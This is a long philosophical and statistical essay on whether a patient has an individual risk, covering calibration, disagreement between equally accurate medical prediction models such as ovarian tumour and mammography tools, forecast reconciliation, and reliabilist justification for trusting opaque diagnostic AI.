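Devanesan thinks consistency alone is a very weak constraint on belief. A person who is 99% sure that the sun will explode tomorrow is consistent so long as he is 1% sure that it won't. Evidence has to constrain beliefs too, so a clinician who knows frequencies for several groups must still decide which of them to rely on, and Devanesan thinks this decision is the whole problem. He gives the example of a patient who takes two drugs. Studies may have measured the effect of each, but in combination the effects could add up, cancel out or do harm. Devanesan holds that no credence would be rational without some estimate of how the drugs interact. He looks to causal models for such estimates and mentions several approaches, but doesn't work one out.

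He is right that updating doesn't help much here. To update on the lump, the radiologist would need to know how much a lump raises the odds of cancer in a woman who has a 10 and an unchanged spot, and nobody has counted those cases. Causal knowledge can fill some of the gap. It matters a great deal whether the lump and the unchanged spot are the same piece of tissue, and the radiologist can find out by looking.

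His conclusion that no credence is rational in such a case matters less in practice than it seems to, because a radiologist doesn't always need a single figure. If she recalls any woman whose chance of cancer is above 2%, and has no good reason to think this woman's chance is below that, she can recall her without deciding between 8% and 40%.

### Does a patient have a risk of her own?

Devanesan still assumes that each individual case has a propensity for beliefs to track. The statistician Philip Dawid denies this. In *On Individual Risk* (2018), he distinguishes an individual risk from an "individualized" one, which is the frequency among people who share certain recorded characteristics with the patient. When Angelina Jolie explained her preventive mastectomy in 2013, she wrote that her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87%. Dawid traces the number to a genetics company's website,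 which gave risks of "up to 87%" for people with a mutation in either of two genes. Jolie presented this figure for a large group as her own risk.

As researchers matched people on more characteristics, the frequency might settle on one value, which would be the individual's true risk. Dawid calls this "deep" risk and finds little evidence for it. Such evidence would be hard to get, because the matching group shrinks with each added characteristic until only the patient is left. Dawid also gives the example of Karl, a student about to take a statistics exam. One could estimate Karl's risk of failing from his results in other subjects or from other students' results in statistics. The two estimates will usually differ, and neither uses everything that is known.

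Dawid then works in the opposite direction, starting with a forecaster who gives each individual a probability and asking how those probabilities should relate to group outcomes. At a minimum, they should be calibrated, meaning that the average forecast matches how often the events occur. A forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain every day in a place where it rains every second day passes that test, but the forecasts are useless. So Dawid requires calibration on every subset that someone could pick out using the forecaster's information, such as Tuesdays after two wet days. Any two forecasters who use the same information and pass this stricter test must agree more and more closely as cases accumulate.

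This result doesn't give one patient a risk. The agreement holds only in the limit, so anyone could change the forecasts for a handful of patients without failing the test. No method is guaranteed to pass it. And the forecasts are correct only relative to the information used to make them. In the imaginary group, a tool that gives every woman with a 10 a probability of 7% is calibrated. A radiologist who gives 1% to the 4,000 with an unchanged spot and 11% to the other 6,000 is also calibrated, and her forecasts also average 7%. Calibration doesn't show that either of them is wrong. Dawid advises using the more detailed information when it is available.

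He also warns that the more detailed the information, the harder it is to keep forecasts calibrated, and that practitioners often have great confidence in clinical judgements that turn out to be far from valid. This warning applies directly to radiologists. It can therefore be reasonable to use only a few characteristics and get a less specific but more dependable figure.

He says of individual risks that "there are no such things!" His arguments show that nobody could identify such a risk, but they don't show that none exists. The difference hardly matters for the radiologist, because she could never check her estimate against a number that nobody can observe.

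Stern, a physician, reaches a similar view through a puzzle about six patients, three of whom will have a heart attack. The patients are divided into a high-risk group, with two of those three and one patient who won't have a heart attack, and a low-risk group with the rest. There are three ways to choose the two and three ways to choose the one, so nine divisions are possible. All nine are equally accurate, but every patient is high-risk in some and low-risk in others. Real risk scores behave similarly. Stern cites two intensive-care models of similar accuracy whose estimates of the chance of death differed by more than 20 percentage points for one patient in five.

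The puzzle shows that accuracy across a group doesn't determine any one patient's category. Some groupings are still better than others, because two of the nine divisions can be more informative together than either is alone. Call the patients with heart attacks A, B and C and the others X, Y and Z. If one division puts A, B and X in the high-risk group and another puts A, C and Y there, then only A, who has a heart attack, is in both high-risk groups, and only Z, who does not, is in neither. With enough patients to count in each combination, a disagreement between two methods can be useful information about the patient.

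### Can a deep network find the right class?

Deep neural networks arguably escape some versions of the problem. In traditional statistics, narrowness and reliability conflict because a model with many variables and few patients fits accidents of its sample (overfitting) and then predicts new cases badly. A deep network takes in thousands of features of an image, which amounts to a very narrow class, but it also learns from many examples, which helps with reliability. Some networks fit their training examples perfectly and still predict new cases well, apparently because training tends to settle on fairly simple solutions and gives little weight to features that don't help. If so, the network comes close to Salmon's homogeneous class without anyone choosing the relevant properties.

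The claim applies only to prediction from plentiful, detailed data, when new cases come from the same source as the training examples. Within those limits it is plausible, and it may explain why software can pick out the most suspicious tenth of mammograms so well.

It helps the radiologist much less. A network can use only the information it receives. The version of Transpara in MASAI did not use earlier mammograms, and a lump that a doctor feels cannot affect the score unless it shows on the image. The tool also reduces the result to a number from 1 to 10, however finely the network distinguishes between images. The radiologist can look up a frequency only for everyone who got that number, which is again a broad class. A finer score would help only if someone had checked it against outcomes, and two equally accurate networks might still score the same woman differently.

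### Choosing where to be calibrated

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". On this view, every probability is the output of a prediction method, which describes a situation by a few of its features and then turns that description into a number. Jolie's doctors, for example, described her as a woman with a certain mutation and looked up a frequency. Different methods give different numbers, and none of these numbers is a property of the event itself. A method needs to be calibrated on the sets of cases one cares about, meaning that its probabilities for the cases in a set add up to the number of events that occur in it.

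Höltgen shows why this is useful with the example of an umbrella. Suppose that carrying one on a dry day causes 1 unit of annoyance and getting wet without one causes 3. If p is the forecast probability of rain, the expected annoyance is 1 − p with the umbrella and 3p without it, so carrying it is better when p is above 25%. If the forecasts are calibrated both on the days above that threshold and on the days below it, the total annoyance a person expects over the year equals the total she will actually experience. She can then compare thresholds and choose the best, even if no day has a true probability of rain.

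The same calculation works for recalls. Suppose that missing a cancer is 49 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman, so that recall is worthwhile when the risk of cancer is above 2%. A clinic that goes by the score alone puts all 10,000 women in the imaginary group at 7% and recalls them all, including 9,300 who are healthy. A clinic that also checks for an unchanged spot puts 4,000 of the women at 1% and doesn't recall them. It recalls 5,340 healthy women and misses 40 cancers, which are as bad as 1,960 unnecessary recalls, for a total equivalent to 7,300 unnecessary recalls. Both clinics are calibrated on the sets they use and predict their own totals correctly, but the second clinic's total is lower by 2,000.

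So choosing calibration sets turns the old question into one about which distinctions are worth drawing. The answer is much the same as Reichenbach's and Salmon's, which is to draw those that matter for the decision, as far as the data allow. That is still an improvement, because a clinic can test the answer by counting outcomes, while nobody can test whether a woman's real risk is 7% or 1%.

However, narrowing the group soon leaves too few patients to check a method's predictions reliably. Höltgen gives an upper bound on how often a sample will mislead. If a method's predictions are too high by an average of 20 percentage points across a large population, at most about one in ten samples of 200 cases would make the error look smaller than 5 points. For samples of 50, the number of women with both a lump and an unchanged spot, the same formula guarantees only that no more than 57% would mislead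 in this way. A good result on those 50 women would therefore give a clinic little assurance that its predictions were accurate.

Höltgen concedes that rare and grave decisions, such as choosing a treatment for breast cancer, pose a further difficulty. Someone who makes only a few such choices can't expect the errors to even out. A method's good record is still some reason to rely on it, but more caution than usual may be sensible. He suggests that we should justify a policy rather than a single act. That suits a radiologist, who reads thousands of mammograms a year and can hope to be right about the total, better than it suits the woman, who has only one.

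## When equally accurate models disagree about the same patient

Two tools can pass the same checks against outcomes and still give very different outputs for the same woman. Researchers call this model multiplicity. Where it is common, whether a patient is flagged may depend on which of several equally good products her hospital bought.

Steyerberg (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Patient-level Predictions*, describes a study in which he and his colleagues measured the problem for ovarian tumours. Doctors want to know whether such a tumour is malignant before treating it. The study's models estimated the risk of malignancy from the patient's age, the tumour's size, how much of it was solid, the blood level of the protein CA125, whether both ovaries were affected, and whether blood was flowing through small projections in the tumour. An estimate of 10% or more counted as a flag, which pointed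 to surgery, and anything lower counted as a dismissal, which pointed to conservative management.

### 59,400 estimates for each patient

The researchers set aside 100 real patients from Leuven in Belgium, 49 of whom had a malignant tumour, and never trained a model on them. They then listed choices that a competent team might make differently. There were 33 ways to build the model, 27 of them versions of logistic regression (a formula that adds up weighted risk factors and converts the total into a probability) and 6 based on decision trees. Tumour size could be measured by diameter or by volume, and there were three ways to deal with missing CA125 results. The training patients could come from Leuven, Malmö or Rome. Together, these choices gave 594 scenarios (33 × 2 × 3 × 3).

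For each scenario they drew 100 random training samples and trained a model on each, for a total of 59,400 models. The samples contained 400, 2,000 or 10,000 patients. No hospital had that many, so they used software to generate artificial patients who resembled the real ones.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a model ranks patients across the whole test set. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with cancer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen patient without it, so a coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. The models averaged 0.92 with 400 training patients and 0.93 with 2,000 or 10,000. By this measure, the typical model was good, and extra data made almost no difference.

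The estimates for single patients were far less stable. With 10,000 training patients, the middle 95% of the 59,400 estimates for each patient spanned 39 percentage points on average, as wide as a range from 5% to 44% risk. The span was 6 points for the patient with the most consistent estimates and 98 for the patient with the least consistent. The recommended action varied less than the estimated risk, because estimates of 30% and 70% are both above the 10% threshold for surgery. Even so, an average of 11% of the models put a patient on the opposite side of the threshold from the majority, and for some patients the models split about evenly.

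Models with good AUROCs can still disagree about a patient because AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients. If a developer halved every estimate, the AUROC would stay the same, but a patient flagged at 16% would drop to 8% and be dismissed. Two models can also rank patients differently and have the same AUROC, as in Stern's puzzle about the six heart patients.

The 39-point range probably overstates how far well-made models differ, because some of the models were poor. Even with 10,000 training patients, the AUROC ranged from 0.83 to 0.98, and some models led to worse decisions than operating on everyone. One of the three methods for handling missing CA125 results also used whether the patient turned out to have cancer, which no doctor knows in advance. But the disagreement doesn't come only from such models. When the researchers varied only the details of the logistic regression,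 the range was still 11 points with 10,000 training patients.

### Why more patients help only a little

Steyerberg and his colleagues divide the uncertainty into three kinds. Estimation uncertainty exists because a training sample is finite, so another sample from the same hospital would have produced slightly different weights. Model uncertainty exists because nobody knows the right form for the model. Applicability uncertainty exists because hospitals measure things differently and treat different patients. The researchers varied one thing at a time, and the table shows the average width, in percentage points, of the range containing the middle 95% of one patient's estimates.

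| What varied | 400 training patients | 2,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training sample | 22 | 10 | 4 |
| Form of the model | 22 | 20 | 18 |
| Measurement and missing data | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| Hospital | 15 | 12 | 11 |
| Everything | 46 | 41 | 39 |

All rows except the second and the last use one standard logistic regression. The hospital row compares only three models at a time, so its figures are rough.

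Random error, in the first row, fell from 22 points to 4. This matches statistical theory, because random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so 25 times as many patients should cut it to about a fifth. The figures in the other rows hardly change. If a formula has risk rising steadily with age when it really levels off, adding patients only makes the estimate of that wrong line more precise. More patients from Rome, where half of the tumours in the data were malignant, improve the description of Rome but not of Malmö, where fewer than a quarter were.

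A 95% confidence interval around a patient's risk usually covers only the uncertainty that comes from the training sample. A hospital that trained one logistic regression on 10,000 patients could therefore report a narrow interval, even if a team that made other reasonable modelling choices would estimate a risk well outside it. Steyerberg adds that more flexible methods need more data. For random forests, which combine many decision trees, changing the training sample alone still produced a range of 17 points at 10,000 patients.

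Experts' choices can matter a great deal even when they all have the same data. Steyerberg cites an experiment in which 29 teams analysed one dataset to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not.

Doctors already face such disagreements with established risk scores. In *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference*, Chang, Diana and Tolbert (2024) describe a comparison of three validated scores for coronary heart disease risk. The scores' developers had used similar risk factors but different groups of patients. Guidelines at the time recommended aspirin for people at high risk but not for those at low risk. For at least 60% of the patients who might have received aspirin, the advice depended on which score the doctor used.

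### Networks that differ only by chance

The ovarian models used a few measurements, whereas a tool like Transpara uses neural networks to read images. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) tested networks on five kinds of medical image, including CT scans, X-rays and breast ultrasounds. For each combination of image type and network design, they trained 50 copies on the same data. The copies differed only in the random starting values of their last layer.

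Almost none of the copies had statistically significant differences in accuracy. But some copies of one design disagreed about the diagnosis for 1.2% of the blood cell images, and some copies of another disagreed for half of the breast ultrasounds. For those images, the diagnosis depended on a random number unrelated to the patient.

The figure of one half includes every image on which even one of the 50 copies gave a different answer, so two copies chosen at random would disagree much less often. The copies also may not have been equally accurate. In one breast ultrasound set, their measured accuracy differed by up to 16 percentage points, but there were too few test images to show whether that was luck. Better networks also disagreed less. When Lockfisch and colleagues used a larger version of one design for the ultrasounds, accuracy rose from 84.7% to 89.1%, and the share of images on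 which all copies agreed rose by 12.8 percentage points.

For some images, every copy gave the same wrong answer. If a radiologist ran several networks and they all agreed, she could be somewhat reassured, but she could not rule out that they were all wrong.

Equally accurate models disagree more on some tasks than on others. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) examines models that predict whether prisoners will reoffend. Many models had similar accuracy but different internal weights, yet their predictions for individual prisoners agreed far more than they would in the worst case. Developers therefore have to measure the disagreement for each tool. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) argues that the European Union's AI Act already requires something like this. On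 this reading, providers of high-risk systems must give information about performance for specific individuals, and they could do so by retraining a model in several ways and reporting whose predictions change.

### Using a disagreement to find the error

When two models give different estimates for the same patient, that may be a reason to trust neither, but it also shows that at least one must be wrong. With enough such patients, researchers can count how many had the outcome and compare that with each model's estimates.

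A doctor with two well-supported estimates for one patient may have no way to choose between them. This is the usual form of the reference class problem. For a hospital that applies a model to thousands of patients, the question is whether two models can be equally well supported by the data and still differ widely on many of those patients. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023) prove in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* that such disagreement can't last if the people involved agree on the data and are willing to correct their models.

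Their method builds on multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018. A multicalibrated model has to be right on average in every group on a chosen list, such as women over 60, patients with high CA125 and patients with tumours in both ovaries. Formally, for every group S on the list,

|average prediction in S − frequency of disease in S| ≤ ε,

where ε is a small tolerance. The groups may overlap, but each must be large enough for its frequency to be measured. This is a practical version of the strict test that Dawid set for forecasters. It doesn't single out one model, because two models can both be right on average in every listed group and still differ about many of the patients in them.

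Roth and colleagues therefore add the groups on which the two models disagree. Suppose, using invented numbers, that models A and B have each estimated the risk of cancer for 1,000 patients.

| Group | Patients | A's estimate | B's estimate | Patients with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A higher than B | 200 | 40% | 10% | 80 (40%) |
| B higher than A | 200 | 10% | 40% | 80 (40%) |
| A and B equal | 600 | 20% | 20% | 60 (10%) |

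The two models are equally accurate overall. Each predicts 220 cancers in total, which matches the actual number, and each has a Brier score of 0.174. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, where cancer counts as 1 and no cancer as 0, so lower is better.

Among the 200 patients for whom A's estimate is higher, A predicts 80 cancers and B predicts 20. The actual count is 80, so B's estimates for this group are too low, and adding 30 percentage points to each corrects them. This lowers B's Brier score by the group's share of all patients times the square of the correction, 0.2 × 0.3² = 0.018, from 0.174 to 0.156. In the second group A is wrong, and the same correction lowers its score to 0.156 as well. The models now agree about all 1,000 patients, and both are more accurate.

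Averaging the two original models would also have reduced the error, but by less. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (Eaton, Goel and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that the squared error of two models' average equals the mean of their squared errors minus a quarter of their average squared disagreement. Here, the average's squared error would be 0.174 − 0.036/4, or 0.165.

The last row of the table shows the limit of the method. A and B both put the risk for those 600 patients at 20%, but the actual risk was 10%. Comparing the models could not reveal this mistake because they never disagreed about these patients. After the corrections, both models predict 280 cancers in total, so a check on the whole population would now reveal an error, and a check on the 600 would locate it. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that the method guarantees agreement without guaranteeing that the predictions are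 true.

### Why the corrections must end

The general proof follows the example. Suppose two models, A and B, differ by more than ε on a share α of all patients. A's estimate is higher for some of these patients, and B's is higher for the rest. At least one of these two groups contains α/2 or more of all patients, and within it the models' average predictions are more than ε apart. Whatever the observed frequency of the outcome in that group, at least one model's average prediction is off by ε/2 or more. Correcting that error lowers the model's Brier score by at least (α/2) × (ε/2)², or αε²/8. A Brier score can't go below zero, so the number of corrections is limited. They stop when the share of patients on whom the models differ by more than ε falls below α.

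The corrections need data from patients who weren't used to train either model. The number of patients needed depends on how much agreement the hospital wants, not on how complicated the models are. In the proof, it grows roughly as 1/(α³ε²), where α is the share of patients still in dispute and ε is how far apart two predictions must be to count as a dispute. Halving α therefore takes about eight times as many patients.

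The method works quickly, at least outside medicine. Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, ran it 4,517 times on pairs of models that predicted outcomes such as income, credit risk and reoffending. It always finished within seven rounds, although the theory allowed for hundreds or thousands, and it nearly always left no disagreements. But they counted two estimates as disagreeing only if they were more than 20 percentage points apart. By that standard, estimates of 5% and 20% for an ovarian tumour agree, even though the first supports conservative management and the second supports surgery.

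A hospital with enough patients could demand closer agreement. Steyerberg reports 1,133 patients at Leuven between 1999 and 2015. If two models disagreed about 5% of them, or about 57 patients, and 20% of those had cancer, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 10% to 30%, which is too wide to settle many important disagreements.

The proof also assumes that both models are judged on the same population. A hospital in Leuven could test models from Malmö and Rome on its own patients and correct them, which would help with part of the applicability uncertainty. It would first have to decide that its own patients are the right group to judge by and that everyone has measured the tumours in the same way. Two hospitals that each did this could still end up with different estimates for the same woman.

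### The patient who is left over

Suppose a hospital has done all this, and its two models now agree to within one percentage point for 99% of patients. Roth and colleagues imagine a man named Kasey who is in the other 1%, and ask why he should care that the models agree about nearly everyone else. They credit the question to Konstantin Genin, who wrote with Grote about trials of diagnostic tools.

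They reply that they can't say anything about Kasey's true probability, but can promise that few people are in his position. The hospital can therefore afford to spend more on each of these cases, for example by sending them to a panel of experts. Or it could use whichever estimate is better for Kasey. Singh and Castillo found that a rule of this kind worked well for prisoners, each of whom got the lowest risk that any model assigned.

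The panel is a sensible answer for medicine, but the benefit of the doubt is harder to apply there. A low estimate helps a prisoner, but a woman with an ovarian tumour is better off with a correct one, since a low estimate could leave a cancer untreated and a high one could lead to an unnecessary operation. The hospital has to weigh those harms before choosing which estimate to use.

Kasey may also be less unusual than the 1% suggests. If the threshold is 10%, estimates of 9.8% and 10.2% agree very closely but lead to different decisions. Du, Ngo and Wu (2024), in *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making*, show that two models can agree closely for almost everyone and still recommend different actions for a substantial share of patients. They also show that reconciling the models can make a decision worse. In one of their examples, a hospital treats anyone whose estimated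 risk is above one half, and two models disagree about two of eight patients. Reconciling them improves the estimates on average and brings the models into agreement about all eight, but the hospital now treats one patient whom it would rightly have left untreated.

As a remedy, Du and colleagues propose also checking the models on the groups of patients for whom they recommend each action. In their experiments, this made the models recommend the same action for almost everyone. The method still relies on counting outcomes in groups, so it can't guarantee that a particular patient's decision will improve.

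The final estimate can also depend on the arbitrary order in which models are reconciled. When Behzad and colleagues reconciled more than two models one after another, one order gave a final squared error of 0.155 on the income data and another gave 0.146. Different errors mean different predictions for at least some people, so a hospital that started with a different pair of models could have given a patient a different estimate.

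Steyerberg concludes that doctors need great caution with individual risk estimates, and that nobody can fully measure the uncertainty because there are too many possible models to try. Roth and colleagues conclude that people who share data can't keep disagreeing much about many patients. These conclusions are compatible because the ovarian study measured how far models differ when separate teams build them and nobody reconciles them, while Roth and colleagues' proof concerns what would happen if somebody reconciled them.

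For a doctor with one patient, Steyerberg's caution is the more useful of the two for now. She usually has one product, can't correct it, and has no second model she can use to check whether this is a patient on whom models disagree. Steyerberg still thinks decisions are better with individualized estimates than without them, but he suggests that developers might accept slightly worse performance across the population in return for estimates that vary less for each patient. A patient's estimate would then depend less on which product the hospital had bought, though it could still be consistently wrong.

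## Does validation alone justify believing one output?

A clinician with only one product must rely on the evidence that it works. In *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, Holm (2023) sets out two views of how much that evidence allows her to believe about one patient. On the Validation View, a clinician is justified in using a tool's outputs once the tool has met the standards of safety and reliability that apply to drugs and medical devices. On the Explanation View, she is justified in using an opaque output only if someone also offers her a post hoc explanation of why the tool produced it.

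The two views conflict over any validated tool that doesn't explain its outputs. Both could be wrong, because a clinician might need something more than validation, such as her own look at the image, without needing an explanation. An argument against the Validation View therefore doesn't by itself show that explanations are needed. Holm bases his case for explanations on the ideal that doctor and patient decide together, and he allows that validation may be enough where that ideal doesn't apply.

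Both views concern using an output, which is different from believing it. A radiologist can treat a score of 10 as a reason to look at the image again without believing that the woman has cancer.

### The comparison with drugs

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and after more than half a century of use, nobody is certain how lithium steadies mood. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used these examples to defend opaque AI tools. He argued that if good trials are enough for a drug nobody can explain, careful testing should be enough for such a tool.

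London also thinks that explanations have a poor record in medicine. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed they were wrong. Researchers expected high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but they stopped their trial early because cancer and death were more common among the people taking them. Doctors' judgements can also be hard to explain. A doctor who decides that a trial's result doesn't apply to a frail patient may be unable to say exactly why, and an equally qualified colleague might disagree. London concludes that preferring a less accurate tool because it is easier to explain puts patients at risk for no good reason.

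His standard for validation is high. He says developers should test a tool on data from many settings and then run trials against usual care, hospitals should keep checking it afterwards, and doctors should use it only for the task on which it passed. He gives the example of a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die and ranked those with asthma as lower risk than average. They did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. The network's prediction was sound for patients who received usual care, but it would have been a very bad reason to withhold that care.

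This is persuasive about using tools, but believing an output differs from prescribing a drug. A doctor can prescribe a drug to prevent strokes without believing that it will help this patient, so if he has a stroke anyway, that doesn't show that she believed anything false. A suggested diagnosis, however, is a claim about the patient, and it is false if he doesn't have the disease. A trial that shows an average benefit can fully justify prescribing a drug, but the same kind of evidence for a diagnostic tool can still leave its diagnosis of one patient in doubt.

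A laboratory test is a closer comparison. Few doctors could describe the chemistry behind a blood test, but they rely on the results because other people have measured how often such results are right. This version of London's argument does apply to belief, but only to belief about a probability. If the radiologist has only a score of 10 to go on, validation can justify the 7% confidence that Fuller recommends, but not the belief that the flag is correct.

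In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point out that aspirin always works in the same way, whereas many algorithms change as they take in new data. Patients can change too. They imagine an algorithm that judges how serious a cancer is and, when an MRI scan is unclear, assumes the worst for people who live near a toxic factory. This is correct at first, but if the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, the same algorithm will overestimate how serious those patients' cancers are. The mistake would be hard to notice, because a patient who had an unnecessary operation looks much like one whose operation worked. Véliz and colleagues think only randomized trials can reveal such overtreatment.

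A defender of the Validation View can reply that the algorithm is no longer validated once the factory has closed, and London's demand for continued checks would cover the case. This reply is fair, but it means a tool is validated only for certain patients in a certain period, and the clinician still has to judge whether her patient is one of them. The product may also differ from the one that was validated, since Johns Hopkins uses a later version of Transpara than the one in MASAI.

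### Computational reliabilism

The Validation View also needs an account of why a good record should justify a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* traces the best-known account to a 1979 paper by Alvin Goldman. His theory, process reliabilism, holds that a belief is justified if it was caused by a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs. The believer doesn't need to know how the process works. Most people can't say how they recognise their friends' faces, but they are still justified in believing that a friend is in front of them.

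*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) applies a version of this theory, called computational reliabilism, to medical AI. Durán and Formanek had developed it for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2019). Suppose a hospital uses an opaque program to calculate doses of chemotherapy. On this view, if the program is reliable, the staff are justified in believing that a particular dose is right, even though nobody can follow the calculation. Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanations of the program could justify this belief. A developer normally uses a second program to explain an opaque one, and the staff would then need a reason to trust the second program.

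Durán and Jongsma list four ways to judge whether a program is reliable. Developers can check it against known solutions and real measurements, test whether its results depend on some artificial feature of the model, look at how well similar methods have worked in the past, and draw on the judgement of experts. In *Response to our reviewers* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021), they add that other indicators could be added and that different indicators support different degrees of trust. Their position on transparency is less clear. Véliz and colleagues notice that they offer their theory as a way to do without transparency, but also write that transparency is necessary for establishing reliability.

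Durán and Formanek illustrate the value of reliability with an espresso machine. After a good cup from a reliable machine, the next cup is more likely to be good than after a lucky cup from an unreliable one. That is true, but it only compares the two machines. A score of 10 comes from a much better process than guesswork, but it is not a good reason to believe that a woman has cancer.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, defines a reliable algorithm more strictly, as one that produces true outputs most of the time. If a score of 10 means "this woman has cancer", it doesn't justify belief, because most such claims are false. A low score does justify believing that she is healthy, but it passes this test too easily. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, observes that if 2% of patients have a disease, any model that rarely reports it will nearly always be right, even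 if its outputs have almost nothing to do with who is ill. In MASAI, a program that ignored the mammograms and cleared every woman would also have been right nearly every time.

Durán agrees that accuracy is not enough. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network to sort ID photos into criminals and non-criminals, and reported about 95% accuracy. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had found a real pattern in the photos. Durán still denies that the network's output could justify believing that a man is a criminal, because who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network was given only faces.

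He is right about the network, but the example is a problem for his definition. If the network would fail on new faces, it was never reliable, and a better test would have shown this. If it would still be right about 95% of people, it meets the definition, and it must lack something other than a high rate of true outputs.

### The generality problem

Reliabilism also faces the generality problem, which Earl Conee and Richard Feldman presented in detail in 1998. A person forms a particular belief only once, so only a type of process can have a success rate, and each instance of forming a belief belongs to many types.

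Suppose a radiologist decides to believe that a woman has cancer if her score is 10, and that she doesn't if it is lower. The radiologist then applies this rule to a woman who scored 10. The success rates below come from MASAI's interim data and count only cancers that screening detected.

| Description of what the radiologist did | Share of such beliefs that were true |
|---|---|
| Followed the rule | 93% |
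| Followed the rule for a score of 10 | 7% |
| Followed it for a 10 with the label for the most suspicious 1% | 28% |
| Followed it for a 10 without that label | 3% |

All these figures are correct, and if the woman's 10 has no special label, three of the descriptions fit what the radiologist did. On the broadest description, the radiologist's belief came from a reliable process and is justified, but on the two narrower ones it came from a process that is nearly always wrong. Each description picks out a group of patients, so under reliabilism the radiologist still faces the same choice of reference class.

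Always using the narrowest description doesn't work because it would eventually cover only a single case, like Reichenbach's narrowest class. In 2004 James Beebe proposed stopping when further division makes no statistical difference, much like Salmon's homogeneous class. Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson replied in 2013 that Beebe's rule either gives no definite answer or keeps dividing until every class contains only true beliefs or only false ones. If it divides that far, any true belief would count as justified, including a lucky guess.

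According to the summary on PhilArchive, another proposal, made by Jack Lyons in 2019, identifies a process by its algorithm (the detailed procedure that turns inputs into outputs) and the psychological variables that affect the processing. This seems to suit software, which has a definite procedure. But if the same version of Transpara marks a tumour on one woman's mammogram and a metal clip on another's, both marks come from the same procedure, because the clip is part of the input. A single success rate would therefore apply to both.

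A reliabilist can answer that seeing the clip defeats the belief, cancelling the justification the tool's record would otherwise provide. Some philosophers regard this as the generality problem again, since believing a flag is one type of process and believing it while looking at a clip is another. On either view, the tool's overall record doesn't settle whether the belief is justified.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a method's global reliability, across all or many of its uses, from its local reliability, in situations closely linked to the present one. A clinician with one patient needs local reliability, but a validation study measures something fairly global. Durán accepts that algorithms may be reliable in one place and not in another, and gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. When hospitals in South Korea and Denmark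 tried it, only a fraction of its outputs matched the local doctors' best judgement. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines reliability as usually giving good results across the kinds of cases in which people use a system, but someone still has to decide what counts as a kind of case.

This choice also matters when the clinician and the tool disagree. Computational reliabilists suggest siding with whichever is more reliable. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) judges this insufficient for now. One difficulty is that the tool might be more reliable on mammograms in general, while the radiologist is more reliable on mammograms with clips.

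Success rates can still be useful. A hospital can choose descriptions as it would choose reference classes. The clinician then relies on the validation data and on a judgement, which the Validation View leaves out, about which part of the data applies to her patient.

### Believing and treating

Durán and Jongsma hold that a justified belief in a reliable output is necessary for acting on it but not sufficient. Suppose an algorithm finds that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Doctors who accept this output can still disagree about what is safest for the baby. Some would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for the first symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill.

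Véliz and colleagues accept the general point, and note that a doctor may be justified in believing that a patient has cancer without being justified in giving chemotherapy. But they doubt that belief and action are so separate in medicine. An algorithm that diagnoses a condition may contain assumptions about what a normal body is. One that recommends chemotherapy may contain assumptions about how much pain is worth enduring for an extra year of life. If that algorithm is opaque, neither doctor nor patient can find out what those assumptions are.

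The distinction defends computational reliabilism against the charge that it would have doctors obey machines. In their reply to critics, Durán and Jongsma also require physicians to be able to judge whether an output is reasonable. But the distinction doesn't help the Validation View, which is about use. If a doctor needs further reasons before acting on an output, validation alone doesn't justify using it to decide on treatment.

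Durán and Jongsma may also ask for too much belief. Most of the women MASAI's radiologists recalled had no cancer, but recalling a woman can be the right decision even when the flag turns out to be false. The radiologist only needs to believe that the chance of cancer is high enough to justify more tests. A validated output can support that belief, provided she has chosen the right group.

### Is a success rate the right kind of evidence?

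Some philosophers think that a statistic, however favourable, is the wrong kind of evidence for a belief about one person. L. Jonathan Cohen gave a famous example in 1977. A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 have paid. The organisers sue one spectator, with no evidence against him except these figures. The probability that he is a gatecrasher is 50.1%. Civil courts normally require only that a claim be more probable than not, yet most people think he should win.

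Even a high probability may not be enough to justify a conclusion about one person. *Statistical evidence and algorithmic decision-making* (Holm, 2023) discusses a case in which 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard, and nobody can tell which prisoner did not take part. The probability that Hank, one of the 100, took part is 99%, but few people would convict him on that basis. Many would convict him on the word of an eyewitness who is right 95% of the time, although the chance of error is larger.

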